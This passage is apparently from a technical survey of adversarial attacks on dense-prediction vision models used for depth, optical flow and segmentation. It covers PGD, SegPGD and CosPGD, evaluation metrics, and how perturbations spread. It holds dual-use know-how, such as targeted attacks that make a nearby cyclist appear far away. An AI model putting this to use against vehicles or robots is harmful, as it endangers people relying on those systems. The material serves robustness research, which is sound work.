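# Adversarial Attacks on Depth Estimation and Other Dense Prediction: How Errors Spread

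## Dense prediction and adversarial perturbations

Dense prediction covers computer-vision tasks in which a model returns a value for every pixel of an image. Given a photograph of a street, a classifier returns one label, while a dense model returns an array the size of the photograph, with a distance, a motion or a class at each position. Cars, drones, robots and augmented-reality headsets use these arrays to locate surfaces and to tell a road from a pedestrian. An adversarial perturbation is a change to the input, usually a small one, that an attacker computes to make the output wrong. Most research on such perturbations has dealt with classifiers. In a dense model, they produce errors across the output array, and other software may then treat that array as a description of the world.

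### The outputs

A depth map records the distance from the camera to the surface visible at each pixel. *Monocular Depth Estimation from a Single Image*, a survey by Liu, Lyu and colleagues (2026), distinguishes metric depth, which is in metres, from relative depth, which leaves the overall scale and sometimes an added constant open. If both are left open and D is a valid relative depth map, then so is αD + β for any positive α. A relative map can show that a door is behind a chair, but not whether the door is two or four metres away.

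A stereo camera has two lenses side by side, and a disparity map gives the horizontal shift, in pixels, of each point between the left and right images. Near points shift more than far ones, so depth can be calculated from disparity. Optical flow gives two numbers per pixel, the horizontal and vertical motion from one video frame to the next. *RobustSpring* (2025), a robustness benchmark, groups disparity and optical flow estimation under dense matching, because in both tasks the model has to find the same point in two images. Semantic segmentation produces one score per class at every pixel and gives the pixel the class with the highest score, such as road, pedestrian or sky.

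A point map extends a depth map by storing a full three-dimensional point for every pixel. MoGe, one of the models surveyed by Liu and colleagues, predicts a point map from a single image. *On Geometric Understanding and Learned Priors in Feed-forward 3D Reconstruction Models* (Bratulić, Mittal and colleagues, 2025) describes DUSt3R as a model that takes two images from unknown positions and expresses the points of both in the coordinate frame of one camera. DUSt3R's successor, VGGT, outputs camera positions, depth maps, point maps and the tracks of moving points together.

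### Why one image does not fix depth

In a pinhole camera with focal length f, an object of height H at distance Z appears in the image with height h = fH/Z. Doubling both H and Z leaves h unchanged, so a car at 40 metres and a half-sized replica at 20 metres give the same picture. Doubling both f and Z also leaves h unchanged, so knowing an object's size is not enough to calculate its distance unless the focal length is also known. *What the Averages Hide* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gives the simplest example, a photograph of a blank wall that could be one metre away or five.

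Some pixels have two correct depths, for example where a window shows both the glass and the room behind it. *One Scene, Two Depths* (2026) points out that current models must still output a single depth for each such pixel, and reports that a simple change to the image's frequency content can switch the depth a model predicts without changing its weights.

To estimate depth from a single image, networks rely on learned regularities. In *How do neural networks see depth in single images?*, van Dijk and de Croon (2019) draw on research on human vision for a list of possible cues, including height in the image, apparent size, converging lines, finer texture at a distance, shading, and the overlap of near objects with far ones. To test which cues a network used, they pasted cars into driving scenes at simulated distances of one to three times the original, and varied the size of the car, its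 vertical position, or both. MonoDepth, a network of that period, followed the distance fairly well when only the position changed, but its estimate did not change at all when only the size did.

Vertical position gives distance through a second formula, Z = fY/y, where Y is the camera's height above a flat road and y is how far below the horizon the car touches the road in the image. With a focal length of 720 pixels and a camera 1.5 metres up, a contact point 36 pixels below the horizon means the car is 30 metres away, and one 30 pixels below means 36 metres. The formula works for any object on a flat road if the camera is level. A network that learns this kind of regularity can estimate distance well on ordinary images but may fail on others. MonoDepth corrected only partly for a tilted camera, and it did not reliably detect a fridge or a dog that the experimenters pasted onto the road.

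### Current depth models

MonoDepth has since been superseded, and in their survey Liu and colleagues trace most current models to one design, the Dense Prediction Transformer (DPT). Its encoder is a vision transformer, a network that divides the image into small square patches, represents each as a vector and shares information among all of them. A convolutional decoder then combines features from several layers of the encoder into a full-resolution map. The survey credits the design with up to 28% lower relative error than earlier convolutional networks, which lost the large-scale structure of a scene because of their limited view of the image.

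The encoder usually arrives already trained. DINOv2 and its successor DINOv3 are general-purpose vision transformers that learn from images without labels, and developers of depth models start from their weights. The depth training that follows draws on very large mixtures of data: 9 million images for MoGe, and 1.5 million labelled plus 62 million unlabelled images for Depth Anything, with older models supplying approximate depth for the unlabelled ones. Such mixtures contain laser scans in metres, reconstructions of unknown scale and uncalibrated stereo pairs. To use them together, many developers train with a loss that first fits a scale s and a shift t to each image and counts only the error that remains:

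min over s, t of (1/n) Σᵢ |s·yᵢ + t − yᵢ*|

Here yᵢ is the predicted value at pixel i and yᵢ* is the true value. This loss trains models to predict shape but not scale, which they recover in other ways. Metric3D converts every image to one standard camera, Depth Pro estimates the focal length from the image, and MoGe-2 has a small separate branch that outputs one scale factor for the whole scene. Marigold and similar models adapt image-generating diffusion models to refine noise into a depth map. They produce sharper detail but require more computation.

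Current models also get the scale wrong without any attacker. Jiang and colleagues ran 11 recent architectures on 4,406 everyday images, with and without the true camera parameters, and counted an image as failed when fewer than half of its pixels had a predicted depth within a factor of 1.25 of the true depth. Even in the best of the 18 resulting evaluations, the model failed on 7.7% of images, averaged over seven datasets. In 78.8% of all failures, the shape of the scene was intact and only the scale was wrong. Any claim about the harm an attack does has to account for these existing failures.

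Evidence on what these models respond to is still incomplete. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) identifies three main families of depth-related features inside DINO: perspective lines, shadows and soft shading, and abrupt changes in texture. *3D Visual Illusion Depth Estimation* (2025) finds that visual illusions consistently mislead current single-image models, much as they mislead people. The most telling experiment on how errors spread, by Jiang and colleagues, used 371 pairs of images from a robot arm that followed the same camera path twice, once over an empty table and once with objects on it. Adding the objects reduced the scale error of 10 of the 11 models, and the improvement was almost the same when the researchers measured only the unchanged background, which shows that content in one part of the image had shifted the estimated distances in the rest.

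In recordings of boards covered with posters, nearly all the models placed the surface too near, by a factor of roughly 1.8 to 2.3, but got its shape right. The recordings with and without posters were separate, so the link between the posters and the distance error is a correlation. Nobody had designed the posters to deceive a model.

Additional views reduce the dependence on such cues but don't eliminate it. Bratulić and colleagues found that DUSt3R, VGGT and Depth Anything 3 form an internal representation of epipolar geometry, the rule that the match for a point in one view must lie on a particular line in the other. They disabled parts of the attention mechanism and showed that this representation depends on matching points between the views. But when part of the scene was hidden, VGGT still inferred matches that the images gave no evidence for.

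### The attack as an optimisation problem

Let x be the input image, f the model and y the true map. The attacker looks for a perturbation δ that solves

maximise Σᵢ ℓ(f(x + δ)ᵢ, yᵢ) subject to |δⱼ| ≤ ε for every j

The index i runs over output pixels, j runs over the colour values of the input, and ℓ measures the error at one pixel, for instance the absolute difference in depth. The perturbation budget ε limits how much each colour value may change. With ε = 8/255, the limit is 8 of the 255 steps on the usual scale. Some researchers limit the Euclidean length of δ instead, which allows a few large changes if the rest stay small.

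This attack is untargeted, meaning that any large error will do. *Adversarial Attacks on Monocular Depth Estimation* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) describes a targeted form, which replaces the true map y with a false one and minimises the distance between the model's prediction and that false map. The false map is C·M + y⊙(1 − M), where M is a mask equal to 1 on a chosen object and 0 elsewhere, C is the depth the attacker wants there, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. The goal is for the model to predict that a cyclist, for example, is far away while keeping the depth of everything else correct. An ordinary attack on a classifier has no equivalent of the requirement to keep the rest of the output correct.

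The fast gradient sign method solves the untargeted problem approximately in one step. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients during training, also yields the gradient g of the summed loss with respect to the input, and for a small δ the loss grows by about Σⱼ gⱼδⱼ. Under the budget this sum is largest when every δⱼ has the full size ε and the sign of gⱼ, which gives the formula in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014):

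δ = ε · sign(g)

A colour value of 120 becomes 128 if its gradient is positive and 112 if its gradient is negative, however small the gradient is. The predicted increase in the loss is ε times the sum of all |gⱼ|. The 321 by 929 pixel crop that Zhang and colleagues use has 894,627 colour values, so very small individual effects can add up to a large one.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* took the success of this step as a sign that neural networks behave too much like linear functions. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested that explanation directly and found the opposite pattern: the networks were more non-linear along the direction of the attack than along random directions. The step still works as a first approximation, but the gradient at the original image becomes a poor guide further out. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes many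 short steps and recomputes the gradient each time. In the form that Agnihotri, Jung and Keuper (2023), in *CosPGD*, give for pixel-wise tasks, the loop runs as follows:

1. Start from the original image plus random noise within the budget.
2. Run the model, sum the loss over all output pixels and compute the gradient with respect to the input.
3. Move every colour value by a step α in the direction of its gradient's sign (against it for a targeted attack).
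4. Clip the total change to ±ε and the image to the valid range of colours, then return to step 2.

The random start matters when the attacker lacks the true map and uses the model's own undisturbed prediction as y. The error at the original image is then zero, so a squared loss has zero gradient there. *Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles* (2025) attacks a depth model built on DINOv2 with a budget of 8/255, steps of 2/255 and 10 iterations. Starting from the original image, a value whose gradient keeps its sign reaches the limit after four steps, and the other six steps affect values whose gradient changes sign along the way. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) uses the same maximisation in training, where an outer minimisation adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images.

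### What the attacker changes and what the attacker knows

The perturbations described so far are digital. They alter the pixel values after the camera has recorded them, and the attacker computes a new one for each image. A universal perturbation is a single δ that maximises the average loss over many training images, so an attacker can add it to new images without further computation. An adversarial patch is limited in area rather than strength, so it can change colours by any amount, but only inside a small region. The input becomes (1 − m)⊙x + m⊙p, where m marks the region and p is the pattern. A patch can also be a physical object in the scene, in which case it has to work across changes in distance, angle and light.

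All the gradient methods above assume white-box access, in which the attacker has the model and its weights. With black-box access the attacker has neither, and must either query the model with images and use its outputs or compute the perturbation on a substitute model and hope that it transfers to the target. Substitutes for depth models are easy to find. Nine of the 11 architectures that Jiang and colleagues tested use a DINOv2 or DINOv3 encoder of about the same size, and all 11 have public weights. On the images that most of the models failed, an average of 92% of the failing models erred in the same direction. Adversarial perturbations did not cause these errors, so the agreement makes transfer plausible but does not establish it.

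### From one wrong label to a field of errors

An attack on a classifier succeeds when the label changes. Attacks on depth or flow estimation have no such threshold, as Agnihotri and colleagues note, because a regression output has no absolute measure of correctness. The attack's effect is the difference between two maps, which a single number describes poorly. An error of 0.1 metres on 100,000 pixels and an error of 10 metres on 1,000 pixels give the same average over the image, though the first may be harmless and the second may mean a car is missing from the depth map. The summed loss in the attack doesn't distinguish these cases either, so it can keep growing at pixels that are already wrong while others stay correct.

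Errors spread by three routes, one of which is across the image. Each output pixel depends on much more of the input than the patch directly beneath it, so the gradient at one input pixel sums contributions from many output pixels, and a change in one corner can alter predictions far outside that corner.

Errors also spread from the image into three-dimensional space. Back-projection turns a pixel and its depth into a 3D point, so a wrong depth moves that point along the line of sight. When the depth errors of neighbouring pixels are correlated, a whole surface moves, tilts or bends, and the result can look like an ordinary scene.

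Errors can also spread to later software and later frames. Liu and colleagues describe systems for SLAM (simultaneous localisation and mapping, which estimates a camera's path while building a map) that take their depth from single-image models. MegaSaM, for example, combines Depth Anything V2 with UniDepth. A false surface in one frame can then affect the estimate of the camera's motion and remain in the map. Some video models, such as FlashDepth, also carry internal features from frame to frame to keep the depth steady, so an error can outlast the image that caused it. In a moving vehicle or robot, a wrong distance can change the next action, which changes the next image the camera captures.

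## Measuring an error that covers many pixels

Researchers usually score a depth map by comparing it with a reference map pixel by pixel and averaging the differences. To measure an attack's effect, they compute this score for both the original image and the perturbed one.

### Scores for depth

Let dᵢ be the predicted depth at pixel i, dᵢ* the true depth, and n the number of pixels with a known true depth. Three scores are common:

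- Absolute relative error: (1/n) Σᵢ |dᵢ − dᵢ*| / dᵢ*
- Root mean square error (RMSE): √[(1/n) Σᵢ (dᵢ − dᵢ*)²]
- Threshold accuracy: the share of pixels where the larger of dᵢ/dᵢ* and dᵢ*/dᵢ is below 1.25

Suppose an attack makes a model place a car at 80 metres when it is 20 metres away. The car covers 2% of the image, and the model is correct everywhere else. The relative error on the car is 60/20 = 3, so the average over the image is 0.02 × 3 = 0.06. A second attack makes every predicted depth 6% too large, which also gives an average of 0.06. The two attacks get the same score, although the first makes a nearby obstacle appear far away and the second hardly changes the predicted scene.

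RMSE does separate these two attacks. The car gives an RMSE of √(0.02 × 60²), or about 8.5 metres. If the root mean square depth of the scene is 25 metres, the uniform stretch gives 0.06 × 25 = 1.5 metres. But a uniform stretch of 34% would also give 8.5 metres, so RMSE can still give two different errors the same score. It also depends heavily on distant surfaces, because a 10% error at 80 metres adds 64 times as much to the sum of squares as a 10% error at 10 metres.

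Threshold accuracy is 98% for the moved car and 100% for the stretched scene, a difference that would look negligible in a results table. It measures only whether each pixel's error is within a threshold, not how large the error is, so a uniform stretch of 24% still scores 100%, while one of 26% scores zero.

Absolute relative error also depends on whether the model overestimates or underestimates depth. If the car is at 80 metres and the model places it at 20, its relative error is 60/80 = 0.75 and the average is 0.015, a quarter of the earlier figure for the same 60-metre mistake. The relative error of an underestimate cannot exceed 1, while that of an overestimate has no upper limit. An attack that adds a false near obstacle therefore tends to produce a lower score than one that hides a real one.

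Many evaluations rescale the prediction before scoring it so that they can include models of relative depth. With median scaling, the evaluator multiplies every predicted depth by median(d*)/median(d). For the stretched scene this factor is 1/1.06, which removes the error entirely. Median scaling hides any attack that rescales a whole scene, however large the change. If the scene's median depth is, say, 15 metres, the score for the moved car remains 0.06, because the car is beyond the median both before and after the attack and so the median doesn't change.

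Scaling can also move the error to the wrong pixels. If the camera faces a flat wall and an attack doubles the predicted depth on 60% of it, the median prediction doubles too, so the evaluator halves every depth. The attacked 60% then appears correct, and the untouched 40% appears to be at half its true distance. For a model meant to predict depth in metres, an evaluation has to report both the unscaled and scaled scores.

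### Scores for flow and segmentation

For optical flow, the endpoint error is the length of the difference between the predicted motion vector (u, v) and the true one (u*, v*), √[(u − u*)² + (v − v*)²], in pixels. Researchers usually report its average over the image, and on the driving dataset KITTI they add an outlier rate, the share of pixels with a large error. Agnihotri and colleagues define a large error as one above 3 pixels or 5% of the length of the true vector, while KITTI's own rule requires the error to exceed both thresholds.

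Even together, the average endpoint error and the outlier rate don't determine how the error is spread across the image. When Agnihotri and colleagues ran untargeted attacks on RAFT, a widely used flow network, ordinary PGD and their own attack, CosPGD, produced very similar average endpoint errors, but CosPGD had a clearly lower outlier rate. They conclude that PGD makes drastic changes at some pixels while CosPGD makes moderate ones at many more. The two scores alone don't establish this. For example, if 100 pixels have an average error of 4 pixels and an outlier rate of 25%, 25 of them could be off by 16 pixels and the rest correct, or 25 could be off by 8 pixels and the other 75 by about 2.7. A lower outlier rate at the same average is consistent with either a more concentrated error or a more even one. Their error maps for four randomly chosen images are better evidence for their conclusion.

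For segmentation the simplest score is pixel accuracy, the share of pixels with the correct class. If a pedestrian covers 1% of an image and the model labels every one of those pixels as road, pixel accuracy is still 99%. Intersection over union (IoU) treats each class separately:

IoU = TP / (TP + FP + FN)

The intersection over union (IoU) for a class is TP / (TP + FP + FN), where TP is the number of pixels of the class that the model labels correctly, FP is the number it wrongly assigns to the class, and FN is the number it misses. If the model misses every pedestrian pixel, the IoU for the pedestrian class is zero. Mean IoU (mIoU) averages over the classes, so small classes count as much as large ones. It doesn't weight errors by severity, so mistaking a pedestrian for road carries no greater penalty than mistaking a pedestrian for a cyclist.

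mIoU can be extended to a whole dataset in two ways, and *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation* (Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity, 2024) shows that the choice matters a great deal under attack. The usual class-wise form adds up TP, FP and FN over all images before dividing. The image-wise form computes the IoU in each image and then averages. Suppose a dataset has two birds in different images, one filling 100,000 pixels and the other 1,000. If an attack deletes the small bird and leaves the large one intact, the class-wise IoU for birds is 100,000/101,000, or 99%, while the image-wise average is 50%.

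### Measuring where the error lies

None of these scores shows how far an error has spread from its cause. For that, the natural quantity at each pixel is the change from the model's own undisturbed prediction, so that errors the model already makes do not count as effects of the attack. For depth, let

eᵢ = |f(x + δ)ᵢ − f(x)ᵢ| / f(x)ᵢ

For a patch confined to the region marked by a mask m, the change splits into two averages:

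E_in = Σᵢ mᵢeᵢ / Σᵢ mᵢ and E_out = Σᵢ (1 − mᵢ)eᵢ / Σᵢ (1 − mᵢ)

A patch that covers 1% of the image and triples the predicted depth inside it, with no effect elsewhere, has E_in = 2, E_out = 0 and an overall average of 0.02. A patch that leaves its own area unchanged and shifts the depth everywhere else by about 2% has the same overall average, but only in this second case has the error spread beyond the patch. When the perturbation covers the whole image, there is no outside, so the error can't be split this way.

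The error on a target object is the same kind of average, taken over the object's pixels. An evaluation of a targeted attack should include both this error and the average over all other pixels, which the attacker tries to keep small.

The affected region at a threshold τ is the set of pixels with eᵢ > τ, and its size is easiest to compare as a share of the image. The two attacks from the start of this section show why the threshold has to be stated. The table uses the same assumed depths as before, a median of 15 metres and a root mean square of 25 metres.

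| Measure | Car moved from 20 m to 80 m | Whole scene stretched by 6% |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute relative error | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| The same after median scaling | 0.06 | 0 |
| RMSE | 8.5 m | 1.5 m |
| Threshold accuracy | 98% | 100% |
| Relative error on the car | 3 | 0.06 |
| Affected region, τ = 5% | 2% | 100% |
| Affected region, τ = 10% | 2% | 0% |

Plotting the share of pixels for every threshold avoids having to choose a single τ. Agnihotri and colleagues do this for targeted attacks on flow, with the endpoint error between the prediction and the attacker's target on the horizontal axis. The curve rises quickly when the attack has brought the prediction close to the target across nearly the whole image, and slowly when parts of the original prediction remain.

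If the evaluator fits separate scales to the clean and attacked depth maps, a large local change can shift the attacked map's scale, so that depth appears to have changed across the whole image. Using the clean map's scale for both avoids this.

### Why plain PGD is inefficient on dense outputs

The choice of score also matters to the attacker, because PGD works to increase whatever loss it is given. For segmentation, that loss is normally the cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct class at a pixel. Lowering p from 1% to 0.01% at a pixel that is already wrong raises the summed loss by 4.6. With two classes, lowering p from 60% to 40% raises it by only 0.4, even though this changes the predicted label.

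The gradient has the same bias. Matyasko, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *TsallisPGD*, give bounds for the gradient g of the cross-entropy with respect to one pixel's class scores, when there are K classes:

K/(K − 1) · (1 − p)² ≤ ‖g‖² ≤ (1 − p) + (1 − p)²

Both bounds grow as p falls. With 21 classes, a confidently correct pixel with p = 0.95 has a gradient of length 0.05 to 0.23, and a confidently wrong one with p = 0.05 has a gradient of length 0.97 to 1.36. The wrong pixel therefore has at least four times the weight in the sum. Where the two kinds of pixel push a colour value in opposite directions, the wrong ones tend to determine which way it changes.

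Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *SegPGD*, attacked a segmentation network called PSPNet and observed that most of the total loss came from misclassified pixels. Increasing the loss at those pixels further did not help the attack, so they tracked the share of misclassified pixels instead of the loss.

In depth estimation, the effect depends on the loss. With a squared error, a pixel that is 10 metres off has ten times the gradient of one that is 1 metre off, so existing errors dominate much as they do in segmentation. With an absolute error, every pixel has a gradient of the same size, so large errors get no extra weight, but neither do pixels that are still correct.

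### SegPGD and CosPGD

SegPGD divides the pixels at each iteration into a correct set T and a wrong set F, and weights their losses differently:

L = (1 − λ)/n · Σ_{i∈T} ℓᵢ + λ/n · Σ_{i∈F} ℓᵢ, with λ(t) = (t − 1)/(2N)

Here t is the current iteration and N is the total number. At the first iteration λ is zero and only correct pixels count. By the last of 20 iterations λ is 0.475, and the two sets have almost equal weight. Keeping λ at zero throughout works less well, because the attack ignores pixels it has already flipped and some of them become correct again. Gu and colleagues also tried an exponential and a logarithmic schedule, and found them about as effective as this one.

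A strict division into correct and wrong pixels has two drawbacks. It ignores how confident the model is, and it has no meaning for a regression output such as flow. CosPGD replaces it with a continuous weight, the cosine of the angle between the model's prediction and the correct answer:

L = Σᵢ wᵢℓᵢ, with wᵢ = cos(softmax(f(x + δ)ᵢ), yᵢ)

Softmax turns the class scores into probabilities, and yᵢ is a vector with a 1 for the correct class and zeros elsewhere. The weight equals the probability of the correct class divided by the length of the probability vector. If the model gives three classes the probabilities 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 and the first is correct, the weight is 0.997. If the probabilities are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 and the first is still correct, the weight is 0.12. A targeted attack lowers the loss instead of raising it. Its weight is 1 − cos, so pixels far from the target count most.

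Agnihotri and colleagues compared the attacks at a budget of 8/255 on PASCAL VOC, a dataset of everyday photographs. Both networks had an mIoU between 76% and 77% before the attacks. The table gives the mIoU after each attack, in per cent.

| Attack | DeepLabV3, 3 iterations | 10 | 100 | PSPNet, 3 iterations | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 10.69 | 7.02 | 7.01 | 13.79 | 5.44 | 3.72 |
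| SegPGD | 6.76 | 3.84 | 2.15 | 9.19 | 2.72 | 0.83 |
| CosPGD | 4.44 | 0.69 | 0.005 | 7.03 | 0.41 | 0.0002 |

On DeepLabV3, PGD makes no progress between iterations 10 and 100, as expected if it spends its steps on pixels that are already wrong. The remaining 7% often consists of regions that keep their original label. The table also shows that a short attack can rank models wrongly. PSPNet looks more robust than DeepLabV3 after three iterations of SegPGD, but less robust after ten. Agnihotri and colleagues claim that CosPGD ranks the models correctly even with few iterations, but their figures show the same wrong order after three.

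An optical flow experiment compared PGD and CosPGD as attacks on RAFT, using KITTI and a target of zero motion everywhere. After three iterations, the average endpoint error relative to the target was 20.7 pixels for PGD and 20.6 for CosPGD. After 40 iterations, it had fallen to 7.3 pixels for PGD and 4.8 for CosPGD. CosPGD performed about as well as PCFA, an attack designed specifically for flow, under a limit on the Euclidean length of the perturbation.

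On image deblurring, CosPGD was clearly stronger than PGD against NAFNet and about as strong against a simpler baseline network. The two networks looked similarly robust under PGD until about 20 iterations, but NAFNet was visibly weaker after three iterations of CosPGD.

The weight is harder to justify for regression than for segmentation. For flow, softmax depends only on the difference between the horizontal and vertical motion, so a predicted motion of five pixels in both directions counts as perfectly aligned with a target of zero. A depth or disparity map has one number per pixel, and softmax turns any single number into 1. The formula as written therefore gives every pixel the same weight in an untargeted attack, which makes the attack plain PGD, and a weight of zero in a targeted attack. A depth attack of this kind needs a different measure of alignment. Agnihotri and colleagues name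 disparity as an application but report experiments only on segmentation, flow and image restoration.

### Testing robust segmentation models again

Weak attacks have made segmentation models look more robust than they are. According to Matyasko and colleagues, early studies that applied classification attacks to segmentation led to a mistaken belief that segmentation models are inherently more robust than classifiers. Later, researchers trained models on perturbed images to make them robust, but tested them with too few attack iterations. Gu and colleagues trained a PSPNet in this way on Cityscapes, a dataset of urban street scenes. Its mIoU was 28.8% under 10 iterations of PGD and 4.0% under 100.

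Agnihotri and colleagues found that the reported white-box attack results for DDC-AT, one of the best-known robust models, were incorrect because its published attack code assumed colour values between 0 and 1 when the images used values from 0 to 255. With the code corrected, 10 iterations of CosPGD reduced the mIoU of a DDC-AT model from 76% to 23%.

Since no single attack is reliably the strongest, evaluators began to combine them. Croce, Singh and Hein (2023), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models*, built an ensemble called SEA from attacks with different losses, some aimed at pixel accuracy and one at mIoU. It lowered accuracy by up to 17.2 percentage points more than earlier attacks, and mIoU by up to 10.3 points more. Halmosi and Jelasity (2023), in *On Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models*, reported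 that DDC-AT was not robust at all. They also measured robustness by fixing the amount of error and searching for the smallest perturbation that causes it. On one randomly chosen image, a normally trained network misclassified 99% of the pixels after a change of less than a third of one step on a 255-step colour scale.

The 2024 study by Halmosi and colleagues is the most thorough of these tests. They ran ten attacks, four of them from SEA, on every image with a budget of 8/255 and kept the most damaging result for each image. On Cityscapes, the mIoU of a PSPNet trained with DDC-AT fell from 63.9% to 0.01%. A PSPNet trained on SegPGD examples also fell to 0.01%, although Gu and colleagues had measured 13% for such a model under 100 iterations of PGD. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because Halmosi and colleagues used different image sizes and had to train the model themselves,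 as the original weights were not public. Every model whose training batches were half clean and half perturbed showed the same pattern.

The ten attacks differed widely in strength. On a DeepLabv3 trained with DDC-AT, one version of the DAG attack, which considers only correctly classified pixels, lowered image-wise mIoU from 49.6% to 45.3%, while another attack lowered it to 0.6%. An evaluator who used only the DAG version would have called the model robust.

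Training only on perturbed images gave some real robustness but lowered accuracy on clean images. A PSPNet trained entirely on SegPGD examples kept a class-wise mIoU of 20.3% under attack on Cityscapes, but its mIoU on clean images was 31.2%, less than half that of a normal model. On PASCAL VOC, a network trained the same way mostly learned to protect the background, which makes up 74% of the pixels. Its pixel accuracy under attack was 46%, but only 9% when Halmosi and colleagues excluded the background.

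The models that Croce and colleagues trained from an already robust encoder did best. The smaller of them performed almost as well as a normal model on clean images. Under the ten attacks, it kept a class-wise mIoU of 32.8%, but its image-wise mIoU was only 13.2%. It often preserved large objects but lost small ones, and the class-wise score barely reflected those losses.

Attacks have continued to improve since then. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025), a benchmark of reliability beyond classification, still describes CosPGD as the state of the art for pixel-wise tasks. A year later, Matyasko and colleagues proposed a loss with an adjustable parameter q:

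ℓ_q(p) = (1 − p^(1−q)) / (1 − q)

The loss's gradient is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by p^(1−q). With q = −2, that factor is 0.73 at a pixel with p = 0.9 and 0.001 at one with p = 0.1. The attack raises q steadily from −2 to 1, where the loss becomes cross-entropy, so it first concentrates on pixels that are confidently correct and gradually gives the others more weight. Over 21 combinations of model and budget, with 300 iterations each, it had the best average rank among six attacks, measured by both pixel accuracy and mIoU.

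Most of the gain in attack strength comes from abandoning plain cross-entropy, and the new attack is only slightly stronger than the best older ones. On the small robust model by Croce and colleagues, with a budget of 12/255, pixel accuracy was 53.1% under plain cross-entropy, 34.6% under CosPGD, 31.5% under the best older attack and 30.7% under the new one. At 4/255, the budget for which the model was trained, the choice of attack hardly affected accuracy, which was between 88.7% and 89.2% under all six attacks, compared with 92.7% on clean images. The model's mIoU fell further, from 75.2% to about 65%, which would be expected if the damage falls mainly on small objects and rare classes.

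## How a local change alters distant parts of the prediction

The attacks compared so far change every part of the image, so their results do not show how far the effect of changing one part spreads. To measure this, an evaluator has to perturb only one region and check how the prediction changes elsewhere. The result depends on the network's design and what the attacker optimises for.

### How influence spreads through a network

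A convolution computes each output value from a small window of its input, often 3 by 3 positions. After one such layer, a change to one pixel has reached its immediate neighbours, and after two layers it has reached pixels two steps away. Layers that reduce the resolution speed this up, because one step on the coarser grid covers several pixels of the original image. If layer l has a window of width kₗ and the earlier layers reduce the resolution by factors s₁ to sₗ₋₁, the width of the receptive field is

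rₗ = rₗ₋₁ + (kₗ − 1) · s₁ · s₂ · … · sₗ₋₁, starting from r₀ = 1

FlowNetC, an early optical flow network, begins with three layers that have windows of width 7, 5 and 5, and each layer halves the resolution. Its receptive field therefore grows from 7 pixels to 7 + 4·2 = 15, and then to 15 + 4·4 = 31.

Many segmentation networks add modules that widen the receptive field further. A dilated convolution leaves gaps between the positions in its window, so a window with three positions across can span five, nine or more. Pooling averages the features over a large area, in some networks the whole image, and the network then combines this average with the features at every position. A change anywhere alters the average, so it reaches every output pixel in one step. The change is diluted, however, because each of the N positions contributes only 1/N of the average.

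Self-attention also connects the whole image in one step, but its weights depend on the image. For each square of the image, a vision transformer computes a query q, a key k and a value v, and it updates square i with a weighted sum of all the values:

oᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼvⱼ, with aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ/√d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ/√d)

Here d is the number of entries in each query. If a small change at a different square j alters its key by Δk and its value by Δv, the effect on square i is approximately

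Δoᵢ ≈ aᵢⱼ [Δv + (qᵢ·Δk/√d)(vⱼ − oᵢ)]

The effect is proportional to the attention weight aᵢⱼ, which can be very small. A 518 × 518 pixel image divided into 14 × 14 pixel squares has 1,369 squares, so if all the weights are equal, each is 0.07%. But a strong perturbation can also change the weight. If it raises the score qᵢ·kⱼ/√d of one square by 5, that square's weight increases to 9.8% and all the others shrink by about a tenth. In models that take several images, the same mechanism can connect squares in different images.

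### Effective receptive fields and the Jacobian

The formula for rₗ gives the theoretical receptive field, which includes every pixel that can influence the output. Pixels near its edge usually have very little influence, because few paths through the network connect them to the output. In one dimension, for example, two layers of width 3 connect an output to five inputs, through 1, 2, 3, 2 and 1 paths. If all the weights are equal and the network does nothing else, 50 such layers have a theoretical receptive field of 101 pixels, but about 95% of the influence comes from the central 23. This central part is the effective receptive field. In a real network, its size and shape also depend on the trained weights, the shortcuts between layers and the image, so researchers have to measure it.

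The Jacobian is the natural tool for this. Its entry

Jᵢⱼ = ∂f(x)ᵢ / ∂xⱼ

is the change in output pixel i per unit of change in input value j. Row i shows which inputs affect one output pixel, which is the effective receptive field, while column j shows which outputs one input value affects. Outside the theoretical receptive field the entries are exactly zero. For a perturbation confined to a region R and limited to ε per colour value, the largest change at output pixel i is, to first order,

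ε · Σ_{j∈R} |Jᵢⱼ|

If this sum is large at pixels far from R, the network can carry an error from R to those pixels. The attacker may not be able to reach the bound at all of them at once, because each pixel needs its own pattern of increases and decreases in R. If increasing one input value raises the predicted depth at one distant pixel and lowers it at another, no change to that value can raise both.

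Yamanaka, Matsumoto and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Patch Attacks on Monocular Depth Estimation Networks*, computed a related map for a single-image depth network with a VGG-16 encoder. For each output pixel, they summed the Jacobian entries for all the inputs in the patch region and took the absolute value of the sum. On a driving scene, the pixels with high values matched the area where the depth changed after they inserted a patch. But because the absolute value is taken after the sum, positive and negative entries cancel, so a pixel with a low value may still be vulnerable. For example, entries of +3 and −3 sum to zero, but an attacker who raises the first input by one unit and lowers the second by one unit changes the output by 6.

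The Jacobian also describes the network only near the original image, whereas an adversarial patch can change colours by any amount. Yamanaka and colleagues traced which encoder features contributed to the estimated depth in the patch region. Without a patch, these features covered a wide area around the region, but with a patch they lay mostly in the patch itself. The patch had therefore reduced the influence of the surrounding scene, which could have corrected the estimate.

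### Perturbing the background to change the objects

Nakka and Salzmann (2019) provide some of the clearest measurements of spread in *Indirect Local Attacks for Context-aware Semantic Segmentation Networks*. They define an indirect attack as one that perturbs none of the pixels whose labels the attacker wants to change. They used street scenes from Cityscapes and perturbed only pixels of static classes, such as road and buildings. They aimed to make the network label moving objects, such as cars, as the nearest background class while keeping every other label the same.

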